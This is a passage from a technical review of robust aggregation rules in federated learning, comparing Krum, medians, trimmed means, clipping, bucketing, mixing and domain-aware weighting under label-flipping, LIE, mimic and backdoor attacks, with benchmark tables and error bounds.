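The LIE attack targets aggregation rules that treat outliers as suspect. The malicious updates are identical and lie near the middle of the honest ones, which are spread out because the clients' data differ. A rule that selects a tight cluster of updates therefore selects the malicious ones.

These are the results for MNIST with 40% malicious clients and $q=0.9$:

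| Rule | Label flipping | Inverse gradient | Backdoor | Double attack | LIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.1% | 10.0% | 79.7% | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| Krum | 75.6% | 61.9% | 16.9% | 62.4% | 11.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.2% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 56.7% |
| Median | 72.8% | 52.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 56.0% |
| Geometric median | 55.2% | 10.0% | 79.3% | 57.2% | 55.5% |
| Centred clipping | 54.5% | 10.0% | 81.5% | 10.0% | 81.6% |
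| Huber | 54.8% | 55.4% | 80.8% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Bulyan | 87.5% | 83.8% | 33.9% | 85.5% | 21.2% |
| FedLAW | 87.5% | 87.4% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 70.1% |

Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum to pick a set of updates, then combines them with a median-like step. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update may lie from a reference point, and the Huber rule gives distant updates less influence. Parsa and colleagues also ran three of the rules with bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates and then applies the rule to those averages.

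Under LIE, plain averaging beat all of these rules, with or without bucketing. Bulyan, among the best rules against label flipping, fell to 21.2%. Its guarantee only holds if fewer than about a quarter of the clients are malicious, so it doesn't cover the 40% column. Under the backdoor attack, Bulyan's accuracy dropped from 83.3% at 20% malicious clients, where the guarantee still applies, to 51.8% at 30%.

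The lowest result in each row is probably the most useful, because a server doesn't know which attack to expect. It is 10.0% for the plain average, about 52% for the trimmed mean and the median, and 70.1% for FedLAW. On CIFAR-10 in the same setting, FedLAW's lowest result was 28.3% and no other rule's was above 12%, so none of these methods made training safe when 40% of clients were malicious.

Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when the attack is weak. On CIFAR-10 at $q=0.6$ with 10% of clients flipping labels, the plain average reached 72.2% and Krum 27.7%. A rule that follows one client, or a few similar ones, ignores most of the information in the other clients' updates.

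FedLAW tries to avoid this by learning the aggregation weights. In each round, the server first combines the clients' gradients (the directions in which each client's error grows fastest) with the current weights to make a trial model. The clients then report their error on the trial model and their gradients there. The server gives each client $i$ a score

$$h_i=w_i+\beta\,\big(\alpha\, g_i\cdot\bar g-f_i\big)$$

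where $w_i$ is its current weight, $g_i$ its gradient at the old model, $\bar g$ the weighted average gradient at the trial model, $f_i$ its reported error, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A client scores well if its gradient agrees with the combined one and its error is low. The server keeps the $s$ highest scores, sets all other weights to zero, and adjusts the remaining ones so that they add up to one and none exceeds a ceiling.

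FedLAW's results come from its own designers, and there are other reasons to treat them with caution. In the tests, $s$ was the exact number of honest clients, which no real server would know. Parsa and colleagues suggest using an upper bound, or starting with all clients and lowering $s$ gradually. Krum and the trimmed mean also received the true fraction, so the comparison with them is fair, but all three may do worse in practice. FedLAW also excludes honest clients by mistake, though this barely affects average accuracy. On MNIST at $q=0.9$ with 10% malicious clients, about three in ten of the clients it excluded under the inverse gradient attack were honest.

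### How many clients an attacker could control

All these tests start at 10% malicious clients. In a system with a million phones, that would be 100,000 compromised devices.

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar and colleagues address the gap between such experiments and real systems by critically evaluating poisoning attacks on production federated learning. Peng and colleagues say that, like their own work, it found the plain average to be robust, but they note that it covers cases with fewer than 0.1% of clients poisoned and offers no theoretical analysis.

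Poisoning 0.1% of a million phones means breaking into 1,000 devices, which is still a lot. If the server picks 100 phones at random for each round, about one round in ten includes a poisoned phone, and rounds with two are rare. A phone with a weight of 0.01 and an update of ordinary size moves the average by at most a hundredth of that size, and most phones in the next rounds are honest.

The argument holds only for updates of ordinary size. Over 1,000 rounds, at least one of the attacker's phones would still take part in about 95, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to install a backdoor with an enlarged update. A low percentage of bad clients protects the average against bad data, but it protects against made-up updates only if the server caps their length.

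The 0.1% figure also holds only if the attacker needs real devices. If a server accepted anyone who registers, an attacker could simulate thousands of clients on one computer, and 0.1% would be far too low.

### When the mean beats the robust rules

Peng and colleagues assume that poisoned clients change only labels and otherwise follow the procedure, and ask which aggregation rule does best under that assumption. They do not rely on the percentage of poisoned clients being small.

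Let $\delta$ be the fraction of poisoned clients. If all clients have equal weights, the mean gradient is $(1-\delta)$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the poisoned average, so it differs from the honest average by $\delta$ times the distance between the two averages. If every poisoned client's gradient is within $A$ of the honest average, the mean gradient is within $\delta A$ of it.

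A robust rule has a different weakness. It can't tell which clients are poisoned, so it may discard honest ones, and the cost depends on how much the honest clients differ. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues prove that the lasting error, measured by the squared length of the honest clients' overall gradient, is at most of the order of

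$$\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the mean}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule}$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the rule can approximate the honest average. No rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, or below 1 once that fraction exceeds 1. So the mean suffers when the poisoned clients are far from the honest ones, and a robust rule suffers when the honest clients are far from each other.

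For softmax regression, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size if every honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. The bound for the mean is then the best that any rule could achieve, up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants, the bounds with 10% poisoned clients are $0.01\,\xi^2$ for the mean, $0.016\,\xi^2$ for the trimmed mean and $0.1\,\xi^2$ for centred clipping. With 40%, they are $0.16\,\xi^2$, $4\,\xi^2$ and $0.4\,\xi^2$. These bounds describe the worst case and don't predict accuracy.

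The trimmed mean does so badly because it can discard the update from the only client that has a given class. Suppose each of ten clients has one digit, and a certain pixel is bright only in 3s. At the start of training, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the parameter that connects this pixel to class 3, the client with the 3s sends $0.9\eta$ and the other nine send 0. The mean is $0.09\eta$, so the model begins to associate the pixel with 3s. The median and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values both discard the $0.9\eta$ and give 0.

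The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client had data from only one class, all aggregation rules lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least, both in softmax regression on MNIST and in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed outright in the neural networks. When every client had a random sample of the data, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression, and most methods did about equally well in the neural networks.

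Peng and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels on the poisoned client from 0 to 100%, which makes the test relevant to ordinary noise. In the most skewed setting, the mean performed best at every level, including zero. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the harm that robust rules do on very uneven data even without an attack.

Later results from Parsa and colleagues seem to contradict this when 40% of clients flip labels. With strong label skew on MNIST, Bulyan reached 87.5% and the mean only 56.1%. The two studies are easier to reconcile at 10%, the fraction Peng and colleagues used in their main tests. At that fraction, Parsa and colleagues found that the mean and the median both reached 88.1%, the trimmed mean 88.5% and Bulyan 89.0%.

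The rest of the difference probably comes from whether honest clients also hold images from the affected classes. At $q=0.9$ and with four malicious groups, honest clients still have about 7% of the images from each of the four classes, or a few hundred per digit on MNIST. A rule that excludes the malicious clients can learn the digits from those. When each class belongs to a single client, no other client has images of it, so a rule that excludes an honest client loses a whole class. Four times as many poisoned clients also make the mean's bound sixteen times as large. The bound may still be the best possible in the most skewed case, but it can be large even then.

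The theory also assumes that clients send a gradient-based message after every step, whereas in federated averaging they take many steps before sending anything. It requires clean inputs too, because the bound on $A$ for softmax regression grows with the size of the inputs. The client that forgot to divide its pixels by 255 would violate the bound even if its labels were correct.

The proof requires the honest clients to differ by a certain amount, whatever the cause. Domain skew could make $\xi$ large, as label skew does, and the mean might then have the same advantage. This is still a guess, because the experiments varied only the labels.

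### When the average fails

The size of the updates matters more than the number of bad clients. If a server accepts updates of any size, one client can ruin the model, either by attacking it or by failing to divide pixel values by 255. Capping the size deals with both cases, but it doesn't stop a client from doing damage with normal-sized updates that other clients' updates don't counteract. The reversed updates at $q=0.9$ probably started out at a normal size, and they ruined the model because almost no other client had the class in question. Bad updates from an institution that owns the only scanner of its kind could do damage for a similar reason.

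Small federations cannot rely on having a low percentage of bad clients. Among ten hospitals, one bad client is already 10%, a hundred times the level at which the average held up in production systems. Parsa and colleagues consider this kind of federation, where hospitals or financial institutions take part in every round. It seems much more likely that four of ten hospitals would buy the same faulty labelling software than that they would conspire, but the effect on the average would be the same. If each hospital's error has length 1, four unrelated errors shift the average by about 0.2 and four identical ones by 0.4. Adding honest clients reduces both shifts, but the new clients may well have the same software fault.

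The accuracy figures are least informative for backdoors. Plain averaging reached 79.7% under the "backdoor" attack, but the attackers gave their marked images random labels, so the model had no chosen answer to learn. The test therefore could not show whether a real backdoor would have survived. Testing that would require giving all the marked images the same wrong label and measuring the attack success rate.

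## Robust replacements for the average, and why differing domains defeat them

Robust aggregation rules work well when honest clients send similar updates, but clients from different domains often don't.

### Five common rules

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately and tolerates any share of bad clients below half.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. With 20 clients and a 20% trim at each end, it drops the four highest and four lowest values and averages the other 12. It tolerates as many bad clients as it drops from one end, again up to just under half of the total, so the server has to guess in advance how many there will be.

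Krum compares whole updates. If $M$ of the $K$ clients may be bad, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $K-M-2$ nearest neighbours. The server then uses only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Krum's condition as $2M+2<K$, which allows at most eight bad clients out of 20.

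The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, hardly changes when an outlier moves farther away in the same direction. It tolerates any share of bad clients below half.

Norm clipping, as described earlier, caps the length of each update at $C$, so $M$ bad clients among $K$ equally weighted ones can contribute at most $MC/K$ to the average. The possible damage grows with each bad client but never becomes unlimited. Centred clipping caps each update's distance from a reference point, such as the previous round's result. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) cites a proof that centred clipping works with up to 10% bad clients.

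### What the rules assume

These rules have no information about which clients are honest, so they use where most updates lie as a guide. This is reliable only if the honest updates are close together.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express this as a definition. Let $\bar u$ be the average of the $K-M$ honest updates and $R$ the result of the rule. The rule has a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, whatever the bad clients send,

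$$\|R-\bar u\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{K-M}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\|u_k-\bar u\|^2$$

The expression after $\kappa$ is the spread of the honest updates, their average squared distance from their mean. If all honest clients send the same update, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that update. If the honest updates are twice as far apart, the definition permits four times as much squared error.

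Some of the spread is random, because each client trains on small batches of its data. Larger batches reduce this randomness, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that they don't reduce the spread that comes from differences between the clients' data.

The older convergence proofs for Krum and the geometric median have a similar condition. According to Li and colleagues, who compared eight robust rules, both proofs require the spread, measured as a distance and multiplied by a constant, to be smaller than the length of the expected update. This condition probably becomes harder to meet late in training, when the average update is small but updates from clients in different domains still point in different directions.

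### When the odd one out is honest

Suppose ten clients send updates for two parameters. Eight honest clients come from a common domain and send (1, 0). An honest client from a rare domain sends (1, 4), because the second parameter matters for its images. The tenth client is malicious and sends (1, −1) to push the second parameter down.

The honest clients' updates average (1, 0.44). Multi-Krum with $M=1$ gives each common client a score of 0, since each has seven neighbours at distance zero. The attacker's score is 7 and the rare client's is 112. If Multi-Krum keeps the nine lowest-scoring updates, it drops the rare client and keeps the attacker. The second parameter then moves in the wrong direction, to −0.11.

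The other rules do somewhat better here, but all of them are farther from the honest average than the plain mean:

| Rule | Second parameter | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Norm clipping, $C=1.5$ | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 0 | 0.44 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 0.44 |
| Multi-Krum, nine kept | −0.11 | 0.56 |

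The plain average performs better only because the attacker avoids sending an enormous update. An attacker that knows how far the rare client's update usually is from the others can keep its own update just within that distance.

Robust rules can fail even when every client is honest. In an example by Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of clients each hold either +1 or −1, split almost evenly. With 21 clients split 11 to 10, the mean is about 0.05 away from zero, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return the majority's value. If the two groups were domains, the model would learn only from the slightly larger one.

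Li and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients so unevenly that some clients had no images of certain classes. With federated averaging and no attackers, the plain mean reached 63.4% accuracy, the median 57.6%, the geometric median 28.0% and Krum 27.1%. This experiment tested label skew rather than domain skew, but both spread out the clients' updates, which are all that the rules receive.

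### Some error remains under every rule

A better rule can reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, and the error of client $k$ is $\tfrac12(w-x_k)^2$, so its best value is $x_k$. The best value for a group of clients is the average of their $x_k$. A share $\delta$ of the clients report $x_k=D$, the rest report 0, and the only information available to the server about malicious clients is that they may make up a share of up to $\delta$.

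The clients at $D$ may be honest clients from a rare domain, in which case the best value of $w$ is $\delta D$. They may also be malicious, and then the best value is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule has to treat them alike, and it must be wrong by at least $\delta D/2$ in one of them. If everyone is honest, the spread is $G^2=\delta(1-\delta)D^2$. The squared error can therefore be as large as

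$$\frac{\delta^2D^2}{4}=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,G^2$$

whichever rule the server uses. With 10% of the clients at $D=10$, the model is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any training algorithm, there are clients for which the squared length of the honest clients' overall gradient stays at least on the order of $\delta G^2$. This error floor grows with the share of bad clients and the disagreement among honest ones, and longer training does not lower it.

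How close a rule comes to the floor depends on its robustness coefficient. Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of gradient descent with a robust rule, the squared gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, list formulas for the coefficients, which give these values:

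| Rule | 5% bad clients | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Centred clipping | 0.35 | 4.0 | 79 |
| Median, geometric median | 4.5 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.3 | 8.0 | 18 |

The coefficients of the trimmed mean and centred clipping approach zero as the share of bad clients does. Krum's coefficient approaches 6 and the medians' approaches 4, so their guarantees allow a large error even when nobody attacks. This fits the results from Li and colleagues. With 40% bad clients, every guarantee in the table is weak. These are worst-case limits, so a rule may do much better in a particular experiment.

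Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the floor can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at the same time. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero, and so does the spread between them, so training can converge fully if the share of bad clients is small enough. They expect most realistic models to be large enough, but it is less clear that a small network could fit several very different domains at once.

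Even then, the theory covers only the honest clients' error on their own data, and a backdoor hardly affects that error. Fenaux and colleagues argue that robust rules stop large deviations in the updates but inevitably let small ones through, because blocking them all would also block learning.

### Averaging in small groups before applying the rule

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix called bucketing. Every round, the server randomly divides the clients into new buckets of $s$ clients, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

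In the example with clients at +1 and −1, about half of all pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the bucket averages is usually 0, close to the true mean. In general, bucketing divides the variance of the honest inputs by $s$.

The test used MNIST, with 20 honest clients in one experiment and 25 clients, five of them malicious, in another. In the first, each successive digit had only a fraction of the images of the one before. In the second, the malicious clients carried out a "mimic" attack, in which they all copy the update of one honest client. A server can't filter out these updates without also filtering out the client they copy, but they give that client's data far too much weight. Both experiments gave clients different classes, and the accuracies were:

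| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of 2 | Mimic | Mimic, buckets of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping hardly needed the repair, perhaps because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. But in the comparison by Li and colleagues, its accuracy fell to chance level when malicious clients sent greatly enlarged updates, possibly because the clipping radius was too large for that setting.

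The drawback of bucketing is that one bad client spoils its whole bucket. With buckets of two, the share of bad inputs can double. If eight of 20 clients are malicious, a random pair has only about a 35% chance of being entirely honest, so on average more than six of the ten buckets contain an attacker, which is more than any rule in this section can handle. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, rules that withstood six malicious clients out of 20 without bucketing failed with it when there were more than four.

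Bucketing also does little for a domain that only one client has. In the earlier example with (1, 4) and (1, −1), pairing the clients leaves at least three of the five buckets at (1, 0), so the rare client still has no effect on the median.

### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues use nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each update with the average of its $K-M$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. This keeps the number of inputs the same but brings them closer together. The method doesn't depend on a random shuffle, so its guarantee holds in every round, not just on average.

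If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing changes it to at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\kappa+1)$$

This goes to zero as the share of bad clients does. But $\kappa'$ is smaller than $\kappa$ only if $\delta<\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always less than one ninth. Mixing therefore has a better guarantee than the rule alone only when fewer than about 11% of the clients are bad.

In practice, mixing helped at higher shares too. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with very uneven labels and four malicious clients out of 17, or 24%. They tried five attacks and recorded each method's lowest accuracy across them:

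| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%, so the best combination still lost 19 points. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest accuracy reached during training, and in real use there would be no way to tell when to stop.

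Mixing can still disadvantage a rare domain. In the example with ten clients, it replaces each common update with an average that includes the attacker's update and leaves out the rare client's, because the attacker's is closer. Nine of the ten mixed updates are then (1, −0.11), which moves the median of the second coordinate from 0 to −0.11.

### Cutting off outliers completely

Wang and colleagues start from the problem that a clipped outlier still pushes the result by a fixed amount. If several malicious clients send far-off updates in the same direction, they bias the result every round. The researchers prove that this bias grows with the share of outliers and with the differences between honest clients.

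Their truncated-quadratic rule gives such updates no influence at all. The server starts from an estimate $v$ and repeats the step

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\ \|u_k-v\|\le\tau}(u_k-v)$$

The server gives full weight to updates within distance $\tau$ of the estimate and no weight to the rest. The threshold depends on the spread of the honest clients' updates and on the share of bad clients. The server estimates the spread from the median of each parameter and the typical deviation from that median. If it doesn't know how many clients are bad, it can assume the largest number below half.

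Once the estimate has settled near the honest average, the formula sets $\tau$ to $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ times the honest clients' typical distance from that average. This is three times the typical distance with 10% bad clients but only 1.2 times with 40%, when an honest client from an unusual domain can easily be farther away than $\tau$. In the ten-client example, eight clients agree exactly, so the server would estimate a spread of zero and exclude the rare client together with the attacker.

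The truncated-quadratic rule did very well against updates that were far from the honest ones. On MNIST, with six malicious clients out of 20 and 70% of the data sorted by label, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 92.1%. Each of the six competing rules fell to 10.3% or lower in at least one attack. When 30% of clients were malicious and sent enlarged, reversed updates, mixing helped the other rules if up to 60% of the data were sorted. Those rules failed when the share exceeded 80%, but the truncated-quadratic rule still worked.

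The ranking changed under subtler attacks. Under the mimic attack, the truncated-quadratic rule reached 92.6% and the Huber rule, which limits outliers without excluding them, reached 95.7%. Wang and colleagues also made one of the six attacks stronger than in earlier work, so that its updates were longer than the honest ones, and a cut-off handles that kind of attack best. They tested only label skew. The rule's worst-case coefficient is the same as that of centred clipping, including the value of 79 when 40% of clients are bad.

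### A comparison with four domains

*DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports one of the broadest tests of backdoor defences under domain skew, comparing its own method with 16 existing ones on two image collections. Digits has four domains of digit images: MNIST, USPS, SYN and SVHN. PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches.

Each experiment had 20 clients, five per domain, and all of them took part in every round. Two of the five clients in each domain (40%) were attackers. The clients held the classes in uneven proportions. Training lasted 200 rounds. The attackers behaved honestly for the first 100, then poisoned half of their data by adding a trigger and changing the label to class 0. Tan and colleagues measured the results on the honest clients and averaged them over the last five rounds.

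They used two main attacks. In one, all attackers train with the same trigger. In the other, called DBA, they split the trigger and each trains with one part of it. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent:

| Method | Digits, same trigger | Digits, split trigger | PACS, same trigger | PACS, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.99 / 99.39 | 81.96 / 98.48 | 85.76 / 100.00 | 87.64 / 99.20 |
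| FedHEAL | 86.59 / 99.00 | – | 86.71 / 100.00 | – |
| FedDG-GA | 84.14 / 98.80 | – | 87.79 / 96.76 | – |
| gPerXAN | 85.44 / 98.54 | – | 89.99 / 99.18 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 77.43 / 98.59 | 79.17 / 87.82 | 80.78 / 100.00 | 80.39 / 93.09 |
| FoolsGold | 60.71 / 80.61 | 62.82 / 49.74 | 78.50 / 48.24 | 75.76 / 20.76 |
| MMA | 79.19 / 33.42 | 79.11 / 1.43 | 88.60 / 99.49 | 86.54 / 99.93 |
| DnC | 83.07 / 98.51 | 84.43 / 97.49 | 43.23 / 100.00 | 29.37 / 100.00 |
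| FLAME | 76.15 / 95.87 | 76.45 / 94.32 | 78.44 / 100.00 | 83.25 / 7.00 |
| Geometric median | 78.69 / 99.36 | 6.77 / 100.00 | 80.60 / 77.27 | 86.66 / 27.43 |
| AlignIns | 58.02 / 62.28 | 59.73 / 54.80 | 62.87 / 42.22 | 67.03 / 22.73 |
| MASA | 62.20 / 34.94 | 64.43 / 41.82 | 77.62 / 12.02 | 77.08 / 11.04 |
| CRFL | 87.07 / 99.18 | 86.77 / 87.65 | 17.35 / 99.77 | 15.74 / 97.63 |
| FLTrust | 11.85 / 100.00 | 11.62 / 100.00 | 15.19 / 100.00 | 19.75 / 100.00 |
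| LockDown | 53.61 / 32.10 | 50.20 / 34.26 | 38.96 / 54.02 | 35.63 / 16.40 |
| SnowBall | 79.86 / 98.47 | 78.42 / 96.87 | – | – |
| DoBlock | 90.19 / 0.72 | 90.92 / 0.81 | 92.25 / 2.22 | 92.14 / 2.32 |

FedHEAL, FedDG-GA and gPerXAN are designed for domain skew, not security. They produced more accurate models than plain averaging did but barely weakened the backdoor.

Multi-Krum had at most eight attackers among 20 clients, which is within Krum's limit, and the backdoor still worked nearly every time. The accuracy in each domain, under the attack with the same trigger, suggests why:

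| Method | MNIST | USPS | SYN | SVHN | Painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.81 | 96.48 | 44.58 | 89.07 | 75.75 | 87.70 | 90.64 | 88.94 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.50 | 98.78 | 30.46 | 84.00 | 89.79 | 83.33 | 97.39 | 52.62 |
| FLAME | 78.62 | 98.35 | 43.94 | 83.68 | 89.53 | 82.74 | 99.74 | 41.73 |
| Geometric median | 98.39 | 93.82 | 34.84 | 87.73 | 83.46 | 78.03 | 96.37 | 63.54 |
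| MMA | 98.40 | 98.35 | 38.29 | 81.70 | 87.49 | 87.83 | 96.01 | 83.06 |
| MASA | 79.86 | 88.53 | 30.73 | 49.67 | 79.16 | 74.27 | 97.69 | 59.34 |
| DoBlock | 98.24 | 97.66 | 72.25 | 92.59 | 90.22 | 94.07 | 96.46 | 88.24 |

Multi-Krum lowered accuracy on sketches by 36 points compared with plain averaging, while raising it on photos and paintings. FLAME, which groups updates by direction before clipping them and adding noise, shows the same pattern more strongly. The sketch domain had as many clients as any other, but sketches have little of the colour and texture of the other three styles, so their clients' updates may have been the farthest from the rest.

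If Multi-Krum kept 12 updates and dropped all five sketch clients, the 12 would come from a pool of nine honest clients and six attackers, so at least three would be from attackers. The scores don't prove that this happened, but it would explain how a defence could exclude an honest domain and still keep the backdoor. The attackers also trained on clean data from their own domains, so their updates probably resembled those of honest clients in the same domains. Tan and colleagues add that attackers can exploit domain skew by hiding their updates among the natural differences between clients.

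It is harder to say how much domain skew contributed to the failure. An attacker share of 40% severely tests any rule, and label skew also spreads the updates apart. The loss on sketches is the clearest sign that the domains mattered.

### The defences that did better, and their cost

On Digits with the same trigger, three defences reduced the attack success rate to about a third, but all three were less accurate than plain averaging. MMA, which combines several measures of distance between updates, lost 2.8 points of accuracy. MASA, which looks for backdoored models by having each one unlearn, lost 19.8 points, and LockDown, which restricts each client's training to part of the parameters, lost 28.4.

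MASA did best among the existing defences on PACS with the same trigger. It reduced attack success to 12.0% but lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across the four domains. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points on sketches and 13 on cartoons, but rose on paintings and photos.

A defence that worked well in one setting could fail in another. MMA reduced the split-trigger attack's success rate to 1.4% on Digits, but the rate was 99.9% on PACS. FLAME held the same attack to 7.0% on PACS but failed completely when the attackers there shared one trigger. Among the existing defences, MASA had the lowest worst-case attack success rate across all four settings, at 41.8%.

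These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and some of the baselines may have had unsuitable settings. FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server trains on trusted data, reached 11.85% accuracy on Digits and 15.19% on PACS, where guessing would give 10% and about 14%. Its attack success rate of 100% probably means that training had collapsed and the model put every image in class 0, so there was no backdoor to measure. CRFL, which clips the model and adds noise, was among the most accurate methods on Digits but close to guessing on PACS. The geometric median fell from 78.69% to 6.77% on Digits when only the trigger changed.

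Tan and colleagues used the recommended settings for every baseline and a single random seed. Settings that suit other data may fail here, and a single run does not show how much the scores vary by chance, so small differences in the table mean little. The failure of Multi-Krum is more convincing than that of FLTrust because Multi-Krum's model still reached 77% to 81% accuracy, which shows that the attack succeeded against a working model.

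DoBlock had the highest average accuracy and the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. Against six further attacks, its accuracy was between 87.9% and 92.5%, and no attack succeeded more than 2.5% of the time. But each client keeps its own classifier and shares only a small module that adjusts image style, so the server never combines the classifiers. The low attack success rates therefore don't show that a server could safely combine complete models from four domains.

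## Setting each client's weight by its domain

Robust rules cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from an honest client in a rare domain. The simplest domain-aware methods keep the weighted average and change only the weights, usually so that domains with few clients or little data count for more. They do not try to identify attackers.

### Averaging within each domain first

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues propose a two-stage average in *Cross-Domain Federated Semantic Communication with Global Representation Alignment and Domain-Aware Aggregation*. The clients train one network to turn an image into a radio signal and another to reconstruct the image after the channel adds noise. The images come from the PACS dataset, and each of the ten clients has images from only one domain (photos, paintings, cartoons or sketches).

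The server first averages the clients in each domain $u$, weighted by data size:

$$w_u = \sum_{k \in u} \frac{n_k}{N_u}\, w_k$$

where $N_u$ is the number of training images in the domain. It then averages the $Q$ domain models equally:

$$w = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{u=1}^{Q} w_u$$

Clients with more data get more weight within their domain, but all domains get equal weight regardless of how much data they have.

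Sketches take minutes to draw and paintings can take months, so the most uneven experiment used 50% of the available sketches and 20% of everything else. The table gives the results on the noisiest channel, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). A gain of 3 dB roughly halves the squared error. FedDoM is the full method.

| Domain | Training images | Weight in FedAvg | Weight in FedDoM | FedAvg quality | FedDoM quality |
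|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 268 | 10.5% | 25% | 20.1 dB | 24.0 dB |
| Painting | 328 | 12.9% | 25% | 20.2 dB | 24.1 dB |
| Cartoon | 375 | 14.7% | 25% | 21.8 dB | 24.7 dB |
| Sketch | 1,572 | 61.8% | 25% | 31.5 dB | 30.1 dB |

The squared error on photos fell by more than half, while the error on sketches rose by about 40%. In a milder experiment, where sketches made up 39% of the data, the other domains gained 0.7 to 1.2 dB on the same channel, while sketches lost 1.1 dB.

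It is unclear how much of FedDoM's 2.3 dB average gain over FedAvg comes from the weights. FedDoM also gives clients a training objective that pulls each client's average output towards the average over all clients. Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of this objective between 1 and 2 but never set it to zero, and they did not test the two-stage average alone. MOON, an older method that changes the clients' training but keeps the weights proportional to data size, gained 1.7 dB over FedAvg. But the new weights probably did have an effect, because FedDoM made results on the sketches worse, as one would expect from cutting their weight, while MOON improved them.

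Equal domain weighting also gives a domain the same weight whether or not it has enough data to train a good model. In the uneven experiment, one client had only 20 paintings, but its weight was 1.5% because two other clients also had paintings. If it had been the only client with paintings, its 20 images would have had the same total weight as the 1,572 sketches.

### A "domain discrepancy" that measures data size

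In *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration*, Wang and colleagues set the weights differently. Their method, F2DC, compares each client with an ideal in which every domain holds the same share of the data. For client $k$, it lists the share of all images of each class that the client holds, and measures how far this list is from one in which every entry is $1/Q$. Under pure domain skew, all clients have the same mix of classes, so every entry in the client's list is about $n_k/N$. With $C$ classes, the discrepancy is

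$$d_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\frac{n_k}{N}-\frac{1}{Q}\right)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{2}}\;\left|\frac{n_k}{N}-\frac{1}{Q}\right|$$

and the aggregation weight is

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma(\alpha\, n_k/N-\beta\, d_k)}{\sum_j \sigma(\alpha\, n_j/N-\beta\, d_j)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the experiments use $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$.

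Both formulas use only one property of the client, its data size. A client with 300 photos and a client with 300 sketches get the same weight, even if nine other clients have photos and no other client has sketches. The number of domains appears only as the constant $Q$. If all clients have the same amount of data, the weights are the same as in FedAvg.

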